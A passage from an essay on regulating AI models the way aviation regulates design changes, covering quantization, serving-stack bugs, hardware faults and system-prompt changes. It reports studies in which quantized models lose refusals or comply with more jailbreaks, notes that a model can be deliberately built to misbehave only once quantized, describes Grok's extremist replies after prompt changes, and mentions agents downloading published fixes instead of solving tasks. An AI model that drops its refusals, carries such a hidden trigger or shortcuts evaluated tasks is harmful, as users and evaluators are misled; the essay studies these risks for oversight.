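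| 3 bits, worst method | 45.7 | 64.4 |

No benchmark here had more than 100 questions, so the quantized models that beat their originals probably did so by chance. The gaps between quantization methods are too large to explain that way. The best 3-bit version of the smaller model outscored its worst 4-bit version by about six points, so the number of bits alone is a poor guide to a copy's quality.

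Lian and colleagues also found that quantized models often reason for longer, even when they remain as accurate. At 4 bits, Qwen3-4B used 5% to 43% more tokens, depending on the quantization method, and one 3-bit version used nearly four times as many as the original. Liu and colleagues had seen longer outputs only in heavily rounded models, so the effect at 4 bits is less certain. Longer reasoning would matter in service because an operator's limit on time or tokens can cut off an answer that the original model would have finished.

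At 2 bits, a model's reasoning can break down. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that get stuck in loops and use up their token budgets. The problem was mild in a model with 32 billion weights but severe in its 8-billion-weight sibling. Retraining can repair much of the damage. *Right On Q* (2026) reports that training quantized models on their own outputs brought 3-bit versions within four points of full precision. For a regulator, though, the retrained weights are a new design.

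Quantization lowers performance more on long documents than on short questions. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and on long written answers. The two 8-bit methods lowered scores by 0.8 points or less on average, while the three 4-bit methods lowered them by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9. Results varied widely between models. With the 4-bit method that had the largest average loss, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on a test of finding facts in long texts, while Qwen 2.5 72B, a model of about the same size, gained 0.6. Even an 8-bit version of the same Llama model lost 11.1 points on questions about whole novels.

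In that study, the accuracy loss in other languages was up to five times the loss in English. The sample text that guides the rounding may be one reason, since *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) describes English-only samples as standard practice. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) finds that larger models lost little quality in most of the 55 language pairs it covers, but some smaller models could no longer translate certain rarer languages into English at all.

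*English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (Borgersen and Goodwin, 2025) found no such loss. They quantized Llama 3.3 70B with sample texts in English, Norwegian and Malayalam, tested the results in English and Norwegian, and saw no significant differences. A large model working in Norwegian is a fairly easy case, so this result is consistent with the losses found elsewhere. An approval that covers a service in Tamil or Swahili would need tests in those languages.

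### Refusing harmful requests

Ordinary quality tests may not show whether quantization has weakened a model's refusals. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 pairings of six models with different formats. In nine of them, quality scores held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a GPTQ version of a Llama model with a billion weights, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points.

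Seven of those nine came from AWQ or GPTQ. In GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, 8-bit to 5-bit versions changed the refusal rate by less than three points. All the models had about seven billion weights or fewer, and other AI models graded the answers, so the figures are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

Kaya found that quantization can make a model refuse more often or less often. When the experimenter supplied the opening words of a compliant reply, a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. On a set of jailbreak prompts, a 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8%, down from 45.0% for the original, but it also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. A third model showed no significant change in either test.

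In contrast, Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions of a Llama 3.2 model of the same size had become less likely to refuse harmful requests, with refusal rates falling by more than 20 percentage points. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different rounding methods, so both results may be correct.

To find out why the direction varies, Kaya added random errors to the weights, matched in size to the real rounding errors. Individual random versions moved refusals up or down by a few points, but the average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the effect, and halving them still made Llama comply with 5.8 points fewer jailbreaks, although the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding. For example, two versions of Qwen2.5-3B both averaged 5 bits per weight, but one shifted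 by about four points and the other showed no shift.

Rounding the attention cache can have the same kind of effect without changing the weights. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had refused before, while its *perplexity*, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. Refusals collapsed at 6 bits in one model and at 2 bits in another, with the rest in between. Even an 8-bit cache could weaken refusals. In a widely used serving program, one 8-bit format made a Qwen model comply with 30.3% of the requests it had refused, and a second made it comply with 7.1%. Xu and colleagues could recover up to 97% of the lost refusals by keeping sensitive layers at full precision or using finer scales, but an operator has to know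 about the problem to apply these fixes.

The problems above are accidental, but as Kaya notes, someone can also deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once quantized. A regulator who tested only the full-precision version would approve that model.

### Minor and major changes to a design

Aviation regulators have long had to decide when an altered design needs another review. Under section 21.93 of the Federal Aviation Regulations, a *minor change* has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is a *major change*.

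Whether a change is classified as minor or major determines how much work its approval takes. According to the eCFR, a minor change may be approved, under a method the FAA accepts, before anyone submits supporting data. For a major change, the applicant must supply the data, show compliance and sign a statement that the change complies. The holder of the type certificate can have it amended, as Boeing did for the 737-7. Anyone else needs a supplemental type certificate, which consists of the original certificate plus the approval of the change.

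The rules for outsiders fit quantization well, because the company that rounds a model is often not the one that trained it. In August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) released a 4-bit version of Moonshot's Kimi K3 suited to NVIDIA's processors. If Moonshot held a type certificate for the model, NVIDIA would be like a firm that modifies other people's aircraft.

The regulation gives no numerical threshold for "appreciable". MARPA's *new proposed standards for distinguishing major minor changes in type design* (2009), from an association of parts makers, mentions considerable debate over the years. When the FAA drafted guidance on the question, the association complained that the draft seemed to add uncertainty, as AIN's *FAA Rewriting AC on Type Design Changes* (2010) reports. Engineers can still settle many cases by looking at the drawing, which is enough to tell them that a new reading light won't affect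 the strength of a wing. But nobody can tell how a quantization method will affect a model's refusals in Tamil just by looking at the method.

### A test for quantized models

Comparing files is too strict a test in some cases and too lenient in others. Patronus AI's *Kimi-K3-NVFP4* describes a conversion of Kimi K3 from one 4-bit format to another that was bit-exact for all 85,085,650,944 blocks of weights. The converted file has a new hash but represents the same numbers, so this is clearly a minor change. The test is too lenient when the attention cache is rounded, because that leaves the weight file unchanged.

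The number of bits, accuracy and perplexity also fail as tests, because copies have passed each of them despite losing a large share of their refusals. Total variation better measures how far a copy has moved from the original, and a copy that scores close to zero is probably safe to call a minor change. But the score does not show which decisions changed. If a copy differs from the original on 3% of tokens, the difference could be in its choice of adjectives or in its refusals.

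The remaining option is to test the behaviours the approval depends on, such as refusals, accuracy in each approved language and performance on long documents. The regulator would name these behaviours. The company would run the same prompts through the original and quantized models and show that each rate stayed within a set margin of the original's. Airbus Helicopters and ONERA used the same reasoning for approximate replication of their weight estimator, but they set the margin on each output instead of on a rate.

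The cost depends on the margin. If a share *c* of prompts changes label between the two versions, and the changes in each direction balance, a 90% confidence interval for the shift in the rate extends this far on each side of zero:

1.645 × √(c / n)

where *n* is the number of prompts. With 10% of labels changing, about 110 prompts are enough to show that the shift is within 5 percentage points, the margin that Kaya used. Showing that it is within 1 point takes about 2,700. Five points is probably too generous for a large service. If 1% of a billion daily requests are harmful, five points more compliance means 500,000 more harmful answers a day. A few thousand prompts for each behaviour is cheap by comparison, and the company needs to run them only once, because a quantized file copies as perfectly as the original.

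Each modified model should always be compared with the approved version. Suppose a provider quantizes the weights, then the attention cache, then the activations, and each step lowers the refusal rate by 0.8 points. Every step passes a one-point test against the version before it, but together they lower the rate by 2.4 points. The FAA addresses a related problem when it decides whether a design change is significant enough for the latest regulations to apply. It considers the change together with all the relevant earlier ones, according to the eCFR. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

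Until a company has run such a test, it makes sense to treat any rounding of a finished model as a major change, apart from bit-exact conversions. For 8-bit weights this will often be overcautious, and a short test should be enough to reclassify them. At 4 bits the results depend so much on the model and the method that a regulator could not sensibly approve "4-bit quantization" in general, only a particular quantized file. Aviation rules similarly limit approval of a major engine change to the specific configuration on which the applicant made it, unless the applicant names other configurations and shows that the change is compatible with them.

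## How much can the serving stack change what identical weights do?

Two companies can load the same file of weights at the same precision and still give different answers to the same question, because the serving stack does the arithmetic and assembles the model's final prompt. Some differences come from rounding errors that change an occasional word. Others come from bugs, one of which affected almost one in six requests at its worst.

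### Sums that depend on their order

On paper, the order of an addition makes no difference. Computers keep only a limited number of significant digits, so for them it can. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives this example, from an AI company that studied the problem in detail:

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

The computer drops the 0.1 when adding it to 10^20 because it is too small to register. If the two large numbers cancel first, the 0.1 remains in the total. Thinking Machines Lab also added four numbers between 10^-10 and 1 and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The true total is zero, but the computer produced 102 different totals.

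Each layer of a large model adds up thousands of products for every number it outputs, and the order of addition can depend on how busy the service is. The scheduler groups requests into *batches*. When a batch is large, each processor core can work through a whole sum alone, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the numerical code may split one sum among several cores and then combine their partial totals.

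Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00 and seven copies of 0.004. A single core starts with 1.00 and loses each 0.004 as it arrives, since 1.004 rounds to 1.00. Its total is 1.00. If two cores take four numbers each, one of them again gets 1.00, but the other adds four small numbers to each other and gets 0.016. Together they make 1.016, which rounds to 1.02. (The exact answer is 1.028.)

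If this total is the score of one token and a rival token scores 1.01, the rival wins when one core does the sum but loses when two cores share it. The model chooses each later token based on the text so far, so one different token may change the rest of the answer. Real processors usually keep more digits than this while adding, so the discrepancies are smaller and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one such near-tie, in which "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% on one setup, while "know" led by 49.75% to 43.91% on another.

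The wording of an answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, even though no information passes from their requests to this one.

### Variation that nobody asked for

This variation is separate from the deliberate randomness in how a service chooses tokens. An operator can turn that randomness off by setting the temperature to zero, so the software always picks the highest-scoring token. The same question should then get the same answer every time.

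Thinking Machines Lab tested this on a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. At temperature zero, it sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and collected 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birth on May 11, 1918. Then 992 placed the birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The larger group must have split many more times later.

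Researchers disagree about why the order changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it partly to the timing of parallel threads, which can finish in a different sequence on each run. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation. It repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got bit-identical results, and it points out that running a language model normally involves no additions whose order depends on which core finishes first. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests returns the same outputs, but the set keeps changing, and customers can't see or control it.

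This disagreement matters in practice because a race between threads would be hard to control, but engineers can fix the order of a sum. Thinking Machines Lab wrote *batch-invariant* code, which adds up the numbers for each request in the same order however many other requests are present. For example, ordinary code may divide a sum over 1,000 stored tokens into four parts one time and a different number the next, depending on how many cores are free. The new code always divides it into three blocks of 256 and one of 232. When the company repeated the Feynman experiment with this code, all 1,000 answers were identical.

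The fix makes the service slower. On a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies, the first batch-invariant version took 55, and an improved version took 42, about 60% longer than the standard. The company had not tried very hard to speed up its code, so the slowdown can probably be reduced. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an implementation of the same idea in SGLang, another widely used serving program.

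Batch-invariant code makes answers repeatable on one version of the hardware and software. A different processor or a new version of the numerical library may still round differently, so two companies serving the same weights could each give repeatable answers that differ from the other's.

### Twelve setups, one model

Yuan and colleagues measured how much the setup alone can change test results. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 setups, covering every combination of two types of NVIDIA processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. They repeated this in the number formats BF16, FP16 and 32-bit FP32. The table gives the standard deviation across setups for a reasoning model with seven billion weights.

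| What varied between setups | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 30 competition maths problems | 9.2 points | 5.7 points | 0 |
| Accuracy on a larger set of maths problems | 1.0 points | 1.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Length of the answer to a competition problem | 9,190 tokens | 5,990 tokens | 0 |

The 9.2-point spread amounts to fewer than three problems, because the set has only 30 and each is worth 3.3 points. On the larger set, the spread is about one point. The differences in answer length are more striking, given the cap of 32,768 tokens per answer. Small rounding differences early in a chain of reasoning can make the rest of it much longer. Models that answered without long reasoning varied far less in length, by at most about 210 tokens on the same problems.

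In BF16, the answers to over 90% of the problems in the larger set diverged at some point between setups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Running entirely in FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time, so Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 just before each calculation. This was nearly as repeatable as FP32 and used 34% less memory.

Most services don't run at temperature zero, and a regulator usually cares more about how often a model fails than about the exact words of one reply. For these purposes, the variation seems to matter little. When Yuan and colleagues used random sampling and averaged 64 attempts at each competition problem, each model's average score varied by less than 0.9 points between setups. FP32 reduced this spread for three models and increased it for the fourth, which suggests that much of the remaining variation was due to chance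 in the sampling. All four models had eight billion weights or fewer, so a much larger model on a much longer task could behave differently.

Rounding noise is a bigger problem for anyone who has to reconstruct a single event. Suppose an airline's assistant gives a passenger dangerous advice, and an investigator sends the same prompt to the same weights at the same settings. A harmless answer would prove very little, because the original request may have been processed in a batch with 30 others and the repeat on its own, which can change the rounding. Unless the operator runs batch-invariant code or records the model's outputs as they are produced, the investigator may never see the fault.

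### Three bugs at Anthropic

In April 2024, some users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. In a comment that the developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the company loaded the model from a frozen file onto tens of thousands of identical servers, all running the same software. He added, "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen." Clinton was making the collapse argument from inside an AI company, and he may well have been right about the 2024 complaints.

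In August and September 2025 users complained again, and this time Anthropic found three faults in its serving stack. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that by then the company ran its models on NVIDIA's processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Each kind of hardware needs its own optimisations, and Anthropic has to keep the results equivalent.

On August 5, a routing error began sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming version of the service with a million-token context window. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% on August 31.

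The harm was unevenly spread because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, the user's later messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Customers who reached the model through other companies' clouds were rarely affected. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of the total on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

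A second fault appeared on August 25, when a misconfiguration on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until September 2. Anthropic did not publish the share of requests affected.

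The remaining fault was in the compiler for the TPUs. The model computed its probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two parts of the program could then get different results for which token was the most probable, and sometimes the program dropped the most probable token. Anthropic had noticed dropped tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

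The workaround had also masked a worse bug. The software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens quickly, and this method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens. Instead, it returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the fault appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after the method and whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, but again did not say what share of requests was affected. The company switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

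None of these faults changed the weights, and a hash check on every server would have succeeded throughout.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users reported. According to Anthropic's account, one reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that checks only the final result may count the answer as correct. The drop in average accuracy was probably also hard to measure. If misrouted answers were 20 percentage points less accurate than the rest, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the average by only 0.16 points, well within the 1.3-point standard error of a 1,000-question test with a score of about 80%. Misrouting 16% of requests would lower the average by 3.2 points, which a careful team could notice, but only if its test questions went through the same routing as its customers' questions. Anthropic has since arranged to run quality tests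 continuously on its production systems.

Engineers also had trouble interpreting the complaints. The three faults caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints seemed random. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could open, and nothing linked a rise in complaints to a recent infrastructure change. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public incident log, shows the company still adding Opus 3 to the list of affected models on September 12, more than five weeks after the routing error began.

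Aviation regulators would classify these faults differently. The routing error resembles a sound item installed in the wrong place, which inspectors look for in an installation conformity inspection. The misconfigured TPU servers are more like a bad production batch. The compiler bug is a design defect in the configuration, since any server with that hardware, software and batch size could have it. A regulator who had approved only the weights would have had no authority over any of the three.

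OpenAI went through something similar that autumn, after users reported that its programming assistant Codex had deteriorated. Tibo and the Codex team (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, found no single large cause. They ran the same tests on each type of hardware in their fleet and removed some older machines that performed slightly worse. They also traced answers that switched language in mid-sentence to a bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model may choose. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Anthropic's TPU servers had shown much the same symptom, but from a different cause.

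To narrow the search, the Codex team removed more than 60 *feature flags*, switches that turn a piece of software on or off for part of the traffic, and planned to remove another 80. Sixty independent switches allow about 10^18 combinations, too many for any company to test.

Some apparent declines in a model's quality have causes outside the serving stack. Users complained about Claude Code for six weeks in spring 2026, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the problems to changes in the product around the model, which did not affect the weights or the API.

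### One open model at many companies

Anthropic and OpenAI control the machines that run their models. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, dozens of companies may offer the model on serving stacks the developer has never seen.

vLLM is a popular open-source program for serving models. In its *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running the published weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM with default settings and sending the model Moonshot's own set of 4,000 test requests. The test counts valid *tool calls*, which are the model's formatted requests to its scaffolding. Moonshot's service had produced 1,286, and the engineer's copy produced 218.

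Most of the gap came from a missing marker, which the software has to add to a chat model's prompt to open the assistant's turn. As a security measure, vLLM passed on only the options that a model's files declared, and K2's files had not declared the option for this marker. vLLM dropped the option without warning, and the model continued the conversation as plain text. vLLM also converted each earlier message that had no text into a list, and K2's formatting code then printed the list's raw notation into the prompt. Finally, vLLM discarded some otherwise correct tool calls because their IDs were slightly misformatted.

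After Moonshot corrected the formatting files, the number of valid tool calls rose to about 1,000, but roughly 300 others still failed the check. In some of these, the model had called a tool that the request did not offer, perhaps one mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's own service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which stops the model from choosing tokens that would name an unavailable tool. Some of the reliability that Moonshot's customers see in K2 therefore comes from the serving stack rather than the weights. A regulator who tested K2 through Moonshot's service would also be testing the Enforcer, and the results would overstate how well the same weights perform at a company without one.

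A signature check on all the published files would have passed in the engineer's first test, because the files were exactly what Moonshot had released. The fault was in how they worked with vLLM.

Moonshot AI had already complained in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that K2's performance varied between providers and that customers had no easy way to check. In 2026 the company released a broader set of tests with its Kimi K2.6 model. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many early reports of poor scores came from unsuitable settings, such as the wrong temperature, so Moonshot began to enforce the right ones on its own service. The company then noticed a stark difference between its service and another company's on one benchmark, tested various providers, and found that such differences were widespread.

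The new tests begin by checking that an endpoint enforces the required settings. Later tests cover images, tool calls and a full programming task. One set of maths problems requires very long answers, because short tests can miss faults in the attention cache and damage from quantization. The sequence took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, a small expense for a commercial provider.

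Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it has an interest in showing that rivals run them badly. Its 2026 announcement also includes no results for named competitors. The vLLM case is better evidence, because the engineer identified each fault and the number of valid tool calls more than quadrupled after Moonshot corrected the files.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, compared providers on a larger scale, using data from the last quarter of 2025 from AI Ping, a service that listed 29 providers of open models and routed customers' requests among them. Prices for popular models mostly stayed close to the developer's own, but speed varied widely. The share of requests that got a slow response ranged from under 0.3% at some providers to nearly 5% at others.

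Providers also set different limits on context length. A contract longer than the limit won't fit, however good the model is. In aviation terms, the same design would have different operating limitations depending on who ran it. Providers also differ in which of the two common request formats they support. For a given model, an average of 12.2 of the tested providers supported OpenAI's format and 3.6 supported Anthropic's.

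Some endpoints reported errors in misleading ways. They might return a success code with an empty reply, or wrap an error message in an apparently successful response. If an airline's scaffolding relied on that code, it could treat a failed request to change a booking as finished.

The study measured speed, context length, price, protocol behaviour and errors. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it did not establish that any provider's answers were better than another's. They also warn that two endpoints with the same model name may not have the same weights, because a provider may have quantized or fine-tuned the model, so even a real difference in quality between them might not come from the serving stack. Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, which benefits if customers believe that the choice of provider matters, and the paper declares this conflict of interest.

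### A chip that calculates wrongly

A failing chip can affect one machine in a fleet of thousands, whereas a software fault spreads to every machine that runs the software. The chip is therefore the closest thing in an AI service to the missing bolts on the Alaska Airlines aircraft. If a chip fails completely, the operator notices and replaces it. *Silent data corruption*, in which a chip returns a wrong result and gives no error signal, is harder to detect and can occur even when the weights on disk and the software are perfect.

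*Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes seemingly impossible crashes at OpenAI in a data service that helps ChatGPT search conversations and documents. The affected machines were not running a model. In some crashes, a number the processor uses to keep its place in memory was off by eight, although no instruction in the program could have changed it by that amount. Engineers spent days on individual crashes and ruled out faulty hardware because the crashes came from several regions and machine types.

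The engineers made progress only after they had ChatGPT write a program to sort every crash from the previous year. The sorted data showed two unrelated problems. The crashes with the misplaced number all came from one region and had started on a clear date. The engineers traced them to a single physical machine, and those crashes stopped when they took it out of service.

The other crashes were spread over many clusters and regions. They came from an 18-year-old bug in a widely used software library, which left roughly a tenth of a billionth of a second when an interruption could corrupt the program's next address. The bug did no visible harm at OpenAI until the company changed how its own software handled interruptions and then increased the load. The engineers had mistaken a unit defect and a design defect for one fault because their symptoms were so similar. They separated the two using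 records of where and when each crash happened, after examining single crashes more closely had failed to do so.

The RocksDB team (2026), which develops a widely used database program, reported a fault that falls between the two kinds. One of its tests had run for four years without failing, then failed twice in two months. Both failures occurred on the same type of hardware but in different data centres. A single worn-out chip can't explain both failures, so the likelier cause is a weakness in the processor's design, and an operator would have to check every machine of that type for it.

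Published rates for silent corruption are rough because undetected errors go uncounted. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild and colleagues, 2021) reports a few faulty processor cores for every several thousand machines at Google. For graphics processors, the best-known figure comes from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). During 54 days of training on about 16,000 processors, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed six of them to silent data corruption, or about one detected case per 400 processor-years. At that rate, a service with 100,000 processors would detect a case roughly every day and a half, and undetected cases would make the true number higher. Training strains hardware differently from serving, so the rate for a running service could be higher or lower.

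A single faulty machine can do a lot of damage before anyone finds it. If a service spreads a billion requests a day evenly over 10,000 machines, each machine handles 100,000 a day. Most wrong calculations probably have no visible effect or produce obvious nonsense. The dangerous ones produce a fluent answer with a wrong dose or date, which looks like an ordinary mistake by the model.

The traditional way to catch a faulty chip is to run the same calculation on two machines and compare the results. tianpan.co's *When the Hardware Lies* (2026) argues that this method relies on software giving the same output every time for the same input, and that AI services mostly do not. If two healthy machines can produce different results because their batches differ, a mismatch is weak evidence of a hardware fault. Batch-invariant code would make the comparison useful again between machines of the same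 type, which may be a better reason for a regulator to want it than repeatable wording. An operator could send the same prompts to every machine each night and withdraw any machine whose output differed from the others by even a single bit.

A nightly check would still miss some faults. OpenAI's engineers ran stress tests on their bad machine for several weeks and never reproduced the error. A one-time inspection before a machine enters service would miss more, because a chip, like an aircraft, can pass inspection and deteriorate later.

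## How much do system prompts and scaffolding change the product?

Ideally, a serving stack leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, but operators write system prompts and scaffolding to change it. A bank and an airline can rent the same model and offer quite different assistants. A hash of the weights doesn't cover the prompts or scaffolding, so an operator can change the product substantially in an afternoon and the weights will still pass every check.

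### How text and permissions act on fixed weights

The model reads the system prompt before everything else, so one new line can shift the scores of every possible token in the reply. Suppose a passenger asks whether a missed connection qualifies for a refund, and the model gives "Yes" a score of 2 and "No" a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it answers yes 73% of the time. If the airline adds a line about keeping refund costs down and the scores move to 1 and 3, the model answers yes 12% of the time.

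The scaffolding also describes each tool in the prompt as text, and the model usually requests only tools it has read about. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured how much text three coding assistants send to the model at every step, counting the system prompt and the tool descriptions. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens, and its rival OpenCode sends about 7,000. mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that gives the model a single command-line tool, sends about 800.

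Permissions act outside the model by controlling what happens to its requests. In early runs of their experiment, Liu and Han let the models use the web while repairing faults in public software. In 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models, the model downloaded the published repair from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The researchers discarded those runs, which had largely tested whether the models could find the answer online, and cut off network access.

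### Two changes to Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. Grok misbehaved publicly in May and July 2025, and both times xAI blamed the instructions that reached the model.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt for xAI's reply bot, Grok. According to the xAI statement in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated things, such as a baseball player's salary or, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily, how many times HBO had changed its name. These replies stopped within a few hours.

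xAI called the change unauthorised and reversed it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". xAI promised new checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without a review, and Grok's system prompts later appeared on GitHub, according to The Decoder (2025). The company did not say what had happened to the people involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes.

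At about 11 p.m. on July 7, xAI updated code upstream of the Grok bot. According to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update unexpectedly brought back retired instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that one of these instructions began "You tell it like it is" and that the update also led Grok to draw on existing posts containing extremist views. On July 8 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

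The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day, and xAI paused Grok's public replies that evening. Musk first said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. The company later removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt.

The checks that xAI promised in May might not have caught the July fault even if they had worked perfectly. They covered employees' edits to the prompt, but the July instructions came in with a software update. To know what instructions a model received, a reviewer needs the complete text that the software assembles for each request, because the prompt in the company's files may be only part of it.

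xAI said the July cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces. That is a fair description of what changed, but the weights still had to be capable of producing such replies. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that he was not surprised, because developers initially train these models on unfiltered online data. With the A320, a brief fault in one computer was dangerous because of a weakness in the software design. The retired instructions may likewise have been so harmful because Grok's model was easy to push into extremist talk. A developer can test for that before release by trying bad instructions on purpose.

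### Three changes to Claude Code

The six weeks of complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 had three causes, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives enough detail to separate them.

| What changed | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default setting: reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Software bug: earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
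| System prompt: limits on the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default from high effort to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly weaker results with much shorter waits on most tasks. A notice in the program explained the change, and users could switch back. Most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible, so the default determined which product most customers got. Anthropic later called the change the wrong tradeoff.

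The bug came from an attempt to save money. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but it did so again on every later turn. The model therefore had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests. The bug affected only resumed sessions, and an unrelated display change hid it in most of the ones Anthropic's staff tried. Finding the cause took more than a week.

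The prompt change was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

That is the only effect whose size Anthropic published, so nobody outside the company can say which change did the most damage. The default lasted longest and reached the most people. It overlapped with the bug from March 26 to April 7, and anyone who resumed an old session in those 12 days could have had both problems.

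All three were design defects in the scaffolding or its settings, since every updated copy of Claude Code had them. A regulator who tested the same models through Anthropic's programming interface would have found no decline, because the changes affected only the products built on that interface. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also plans to introduce riskier changes gradually and to have more of its staff use the public version.

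### One model under several scaffolds

Researchers measure the effect of scaffolding, which many of them call a *harness*, by running one model on the same tasks with different scaffolds. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) made 21,730 such runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000.

A scaffold built for the type of task scored higher than a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on a benchmark for reproducing scientific results and in 11 of 12 on one for repairing software. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with the other. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) points out that each of the leaderboard's benchmarks has only two scaffolds, which is a narrow basis for general conclusions.

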